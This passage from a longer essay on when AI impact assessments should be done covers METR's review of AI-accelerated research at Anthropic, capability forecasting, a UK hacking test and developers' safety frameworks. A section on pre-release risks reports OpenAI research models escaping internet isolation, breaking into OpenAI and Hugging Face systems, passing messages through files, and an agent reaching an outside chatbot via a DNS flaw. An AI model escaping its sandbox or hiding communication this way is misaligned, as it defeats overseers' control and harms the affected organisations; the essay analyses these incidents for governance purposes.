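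METR had much more access to Anthropic that autumn. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

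In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Wider access did not remove this uncertainty. METR explains that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

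Access to private documents revealed something that no test of a model could. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. The company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was compatible with these estimates, but readers could not tell from it how close to a factor of two the company thought it was.

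METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold set as an early warning in Anthropic's safety policy.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redactions resemble the "not known" entries that American agencies once had to write, although Anthropic and METR do know what was removed.

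The arrangement is also slow compared with the pace of new releases. METR's work took eleven weeks. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and released the next version on 9 November, less than ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An outside team that began an equally long study of Fable 5.1 on the day its card appeared would not have finished before the new model replaced it.

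## Whether an early assessment can map risks that appear later

Assessors who wait for a finished model know more about it but can change less. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee most of its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so many firms and households depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on cars in the early 1900s. Its members thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, because nobody could yet foresee how cars would affect cities.

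Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes rather than try to predict better, and therefore to prefer decisions they could reverse quickly and cheaply. So an early impact assessment can be useful even when it predicts little, if the assessors arrange in advance how someone will notice a new risk and what they will do about it.

### What assessors can record in advance

Suppose a developer is about to train a general-purpose model that the housing office will later use for a tenants' helpline. A risk can appear late for several reasons, and the people who write an early assessment can do something different about each.

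Before training a model, a developer sometimes knows the kind of risk it poses but not the size. For example, the developer knows that a strong language model might help people break into computer networks, but not whether this one will be able to guess a weak password or take over a bank. It can still list hacking as a category and set a threshold, a test result that will oblige it to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has such thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI could write these rules without knowing which model would reach either level, or when.

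Other risks come from later changes. The office might connect the helpline to its filing system so that it can submit objections for tenants, parliament might shorten the deadline for objecting, or the provider might replace the model. Nobody can measure these risks at the start, but the assessment can list changes that will trigger a review. A trigger works only if someone notices the change. The office will know if it connects the filing system, and it can read about a new law, but it may not hear about a new model unless its contract requires the provider to announce one.

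There are also kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, and Sandvig feared there would be many. The assessors cannot record a category or a threshold for these risks. They can only name someone who will read complaints that fit no category and has the authority to switch off the helpline.

How many harms count as unforeseen in this sense depends partly on how broad the categories are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "loss of control", which includes a model evading its developer's controls. A model that escaped by a route nobody had imagined would still belong in that category. A category is useful when it is narrow enough to suggest a test. If an office listed the even broader category "harm to tenants", any harm to a tenant would count as foreseen, but the office would have learned nothing by listing it.

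Assessors may identify a good category of risk but be unable to quantify it. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate how probable or how bad the undesirable outcomes are. This is a problem for European assessors, since the AI Act defines risk by probability and severity. Thresholds partly avoid the problem, because a developer can promise to stop training if a model breaks into a well-defended network without knowing how likely that is.

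### One model from design to its first update

The table follows the helpline's model through five stages. The provider makes the entries in the first three, and the office joins in when it adopts the model.

| Entry | Design | Training | Tests before release | Helpline in use | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General aims | The same | Uses the provider advises against | Advice to tenants in one city | Advice, and now filing objections |
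| Ability to break into networks | A category and a threshold | First measurements on unfinished versions | A test score | Reports of misuse | The old score may be too low |
| Wrong advice about evictions | Nothing, unless someone thinks of tenants | Nothing | An error rate on testers' questions, if they asked any about housing | An error rate on tenants' real questions | Unknown until the office takes a new sample |
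| Harm from a wrongly filed objection | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A trigger: review before connecting any other system | An estimate from a trial on old cases |
| Harms nobody has thought of | The name of someone who will look | Odd behaviour that monitors notice | Surprises from testers without a checklist | Complaints that fit no category | More such complaints |

Most of the entries that matter to a tenant are blank until the helpline opens. The provider could have left them blank in good faith, because it did not yet know its customers. It can decide early how it will treat hacking, since the model's ability to hack does not depend much on who buys it.

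The last column also shows that knowledge of a system can become outdated. If the office found in spring that the helpline gave a wrong deadline in 2 per cent of eviction cases, it no longer knows the rate after the provider updates the model in June. An assessment needs to give the date and model version for every measurement so that readers don't apply old figures to a new system.

### How well people have forecast what models will do

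Providers could fill in more of the early columns if they could predict a model's abilities before training it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, argued that this was often impossible. They described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and nobody could have predicted in large models by extrapolating from small ones. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved abruptly.

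Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the abruptness often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the correct answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the test counts only perfect answers, the model's score is *p*¹⁰.

| Digits right | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
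| 70 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 82 per cent |

Researchers who counted correct digits would have seen steady progress, while those who counted only fully correct answers saw no progress and then a sudden jump. Forecasters can use the smoother measure, but it is less reassuring for assessors because many harms resemble the stricter test. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network still fails, so a small improvement in the reliability of each step can make the whole attack practical.

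Developers now track a particularly smooth measure called pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Its loss on a text of *N* fragments is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier fragments),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes as Anthropic's chief science officer that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave well.

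In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster extending the old line from February to November would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02, but on the new line it fell by almost 0.12.

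People disagree about what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the benefits of the delayed research then arrived all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits testing the models on only a small amount of text. The curve may soon flatten if OpenAI was catching up, or get steeper if AI is speeding up the research. An assessor writing at the end of 2026 would have to allow for both.

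Even an accurate forecast of loss would be far from enough for an assessor to list a system's harms. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of its progress in that time came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has remarked.

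OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still wants to use loss, though more as a threshold than as a forecast. He proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. They object that developers could game it, and Pachocki concedes that loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. Lorica reports that Kaplan's company also worries that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

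Forecasters have done better at predicting the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR expected this length to double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists several models, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that reached the predicted length one to three months early. That error would hardly matter to a developer that had left some slack in its testing schedule. But doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, and a later LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates tenfold annual growth. At that rate, a one-year forecast based on the seven-month doubling would be too low by a factor of about three.

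Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration in three of four measures, at about the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Progress on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, stayed linear. A forecaster who is right about average progress might therefore still be wrong about the ability that matters to a particular assessment.

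In these cases, the surprise has mostly been that progress was faster than expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had already expected fast progress, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they called METR's October estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research "very unexpected" and moved their own forecasts earlier. An assessor should probably schedule the next review earlier than the trend suggests. She may also need new tests by then, because the abilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

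### A hacking test that models failed and then always passed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It was AISI's hardest hacking test, with strong defences and no planted weaknesses. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two of its successors broke in on every run they completed.

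*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the successors did this in 11 of 11 runs and 12 of 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

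GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were evidence only about that model, because a score of zero is the same whether a model is one step from success or twenty. A developer that had cited those failures as a reason to expect little from the next model would have been badly wrong. The pass rate also can't distinguish between the two models that now always succeed, but time and cost can. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. Partial measures like these, or the number of steps a model completes before it gets stuck, would give assessors earlier warning than a pass or a fail.

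OpenAI had some warning of this result. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. AISI considers its own results in December consistent with that rating. OpenAI had named the category and described the level in advance, and it got some months' notice because someone tested the model well before the release date. That is about as much as one can ask of an early assessment of a known kind of risk.

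### Risks that arise before release

Assessments are usually due before a system goes into use, on the assumption that it can do little harm until then. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 weaken that assumption. They are part of the background to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November document on how the company controls its models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the details.

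In July, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software store. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a law that required assessments only before release would not have covered that model.

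In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 20 September, after training had resumed, an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

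OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards. The step from research to staff use matters because the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment methods alone to prevent harm.

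OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes written safety arguments at an earlier point. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, like those aviation and nuclear engineers write, an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

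Reviews between stages assess a model each time its access to the outside world grows, which is better than assessing it once at the end. But OpenAI's own people conduct them, so their value depends on whether those people would hold a model back. The September pause is some evidence that they would. It also shows how much a developer can prepare for an escape that it can't predict in detail. OpenAI had foreseen that a model might reach the internet, though not that this one would do so through DNS. General monitoring caught it anyway, but the response was too slow. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

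### Schedules and triggers in the law

Canadian departments must complete their questionnaire when they design a system and again before they launch it. Afterwards they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The second time they complete it, departments can replace guesses with test results, but they may not, because the scoring of unknown answers gives officials little reason to find out more in between.

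European law relies more on triggers. Under the GDPR, an organisation must review its data protection assessment at least when the risk changes. A deployer that has carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment must update it if the deployer "considers" that one of the required elements has changed or is out of date. The bank in the loan example would notice if it began to use its credit model for mortgages, but it might still consider its assessment up to date if the developer of the underlying language model improved that model without announcing the change.

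The AI Act requires the company that makes a high-risk system, the provider, to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. Fry explains that after a substantial change, the system must again pass its conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements. However, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial. This gives the provider a reason to map later changes early and to keep the system within the limits it described.

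Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have a schedule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider its model reports at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. A company could satisfy the six-month rule by deciding twice a year that nothing needs to change, and outsiders would need to see its reasons to judge whether that was sensible.

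Testing on a schedule limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If the housing office tests its rent-support model every six months and a fault can arise at any time, the office will take three months on average to find it. At 200 applications a week, that is 2,600 applications. If the fault wrongly delays two in every hundred, 52 people will have waited for their money before anyone notices. Testing after each announced update could find some faults within a week, but it would miss those caused by a rise in rents or a new group of applicants, so the office needs both kinds of test.

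### Documentation that changes with the system

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that a better timetable is not enough unless the document has a place to record what people learn later. They criticise model cards, which are short reports on a model's performance, for describing a model at a single point in time. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with safety filters and feedback from users. A card for each part would not have shown how the whole chatbot behaved as users' feedback changed it.

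They accuse algorithmic impact assessments of the opposite fault, which is that officials describe a system's effects but not the design choices that might produce them. Mehta and colleagues found that a completed Canadian assessment of a tool for evaluating employee reviews contained yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate. The department had to state whether it had documented processes for handling unexpected impacts, but not how designers expected the tool to work, so nobody could later compare the expectation with the result. China's filing system for algorithms requires short written answers, but the public part of a filing on Weibo's list of popular searches was so general that two researchers thought an outsider could have guessed it.

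Canada's 2025 revision of the form addressed part of this criticism, but officials still do not have to predict how a system will behave and revisit that prediction later.

Mehta and colleagues prefer a format called Reward Reports. Designers state what the system should optimise, how it might fail and which outside groups it will affect. They also describe how they evaluate it and keep a changelog, a dated list of every change. A changelog for the housing office's rent-support model might look like this.

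| Date | Change | Expected effect | Measured effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Office retrains the model on last year's files | Wrongful refusals of people born abroad fall from 30 to 20 per cent | They fall to 24 per cent | Keep the new version |
| June | Provider replaces the payslip reader | None | Wrongful refusals of people with foreign payslips double | Return to the old reader |
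| September | City raises the income limit | None | Not yet measured | Caseworkers decide cases near the limit |

The third column is the most useful for risks that appear late, because it lets readers measure how well the office predicts them. After two years, a reader could count how often "none" turned out to be right and use that to judge how far to trust later entries of "none".

Mehta and colleagues admit that Reward Reports do not track performance on fixed measures over time. They suggest adding standard tests and sorting users' complaints under the same headings, such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. This would help an office follow problems it already knows about, but it could hide new ones, because a complaint about an unforeseen harm would be filed under the nearest heading or lost. A category for complaints that fit no other heading would be easy to add.

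### What developers promise to look for

Large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means that a framework does not mention the practice, and 10 per cent means that it barely mentions it. The median overall score was 18 per cent.

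All twelve companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) scored between 0 and 10 per cent on finding new kinds of risk, and almost all the scores were zero. Amazon and G42 suggested that attacks by hired testers might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve described a process for discovering them. Scores for related promises were somewhat better.

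| Promise | Companies with 10 per cent or less |
|---|---|
| Look for new kinds of risk | 12 of 12 |
| Use testers' findings to revise the company's account of how harm could occur | 12 of 12 |
| Watch for outside changes that raise the risk, such as better-equipped attackers | 10 of 12 |
| Monitor for new kinds of risk after release | 9 of 12 |
| Test models at stated intervals | 7 of 12 |

The last row shows that companies can make firm promises about when to retest. Anthropic got full marks for setting both a time interval and an amount of additional computing after which it would test again. Naver got 90 per cent for testing every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Both schemes suit known kinds of risk, but a company that keeps testing for the same dangers may never look for new ones.

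These scores are for documents, so they may underrate companies that do more than they promise. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended attacks on its models in 2022, but got no credit for them because its framework did not commit it to continue. The frameworks have also changed since they were scored. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their standard is deliberately high, and the organisation that did the scoring had helped with one of the twelve frameworks, G42's. None of this accounts for a row of near-zero scores, since a company can easily promise to pay a few people to explore a model without a checklist and to publish what surprised them.

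Discretionary wording is a further weakness, because an outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise worded this way. Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks to companies that said they "may consider" a step than to those that said they will take it. In its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI still writes that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life.

### Whether updates happen and what they leave out

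Most evidence on whether organisations keep assessments up to date comes from single cases. Canada's employment department updated its Employment Insurance assessment within ten months, but the new version contained less information about how a mistake could affect a claimant. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 after changing a safeguard, which left readers better informed.

Stelling and colleagues describe a less encouraging update. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed the capability thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August. Whatever its reasons, anyone who read only the final version would not know that the thresholds had existed. The company also released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. Stelling and colleagues found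 other commitments that had become weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation, and they note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

A systematic count would be more informative than these examples. Canada's data portal shows when departments released their assessments, so a researcher could check how many kept to their schedules. Comparing what each revision added and removed would take longer, but it would be necessary because newer assessments are not always more complete, as the Employment Insurance case shows.

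An update also comes too late if the organisation can no longer act on it. Suppose the housing office closes its telephone line when the chatbot helpline opens and dismisses the twelve people who answered it. Two years later, a review finds that the chatbot gives one tenant in twenty the wrong deadline. The office could switch it off, but tenants would then have nobody to ask. This is the part of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology has become hard to change by the time its harms are known. The office could have dealt with it at the design stage, without predicting anything about the model, by writing down how many staff it would keep, how quickly they could take over and what that would cost each year.
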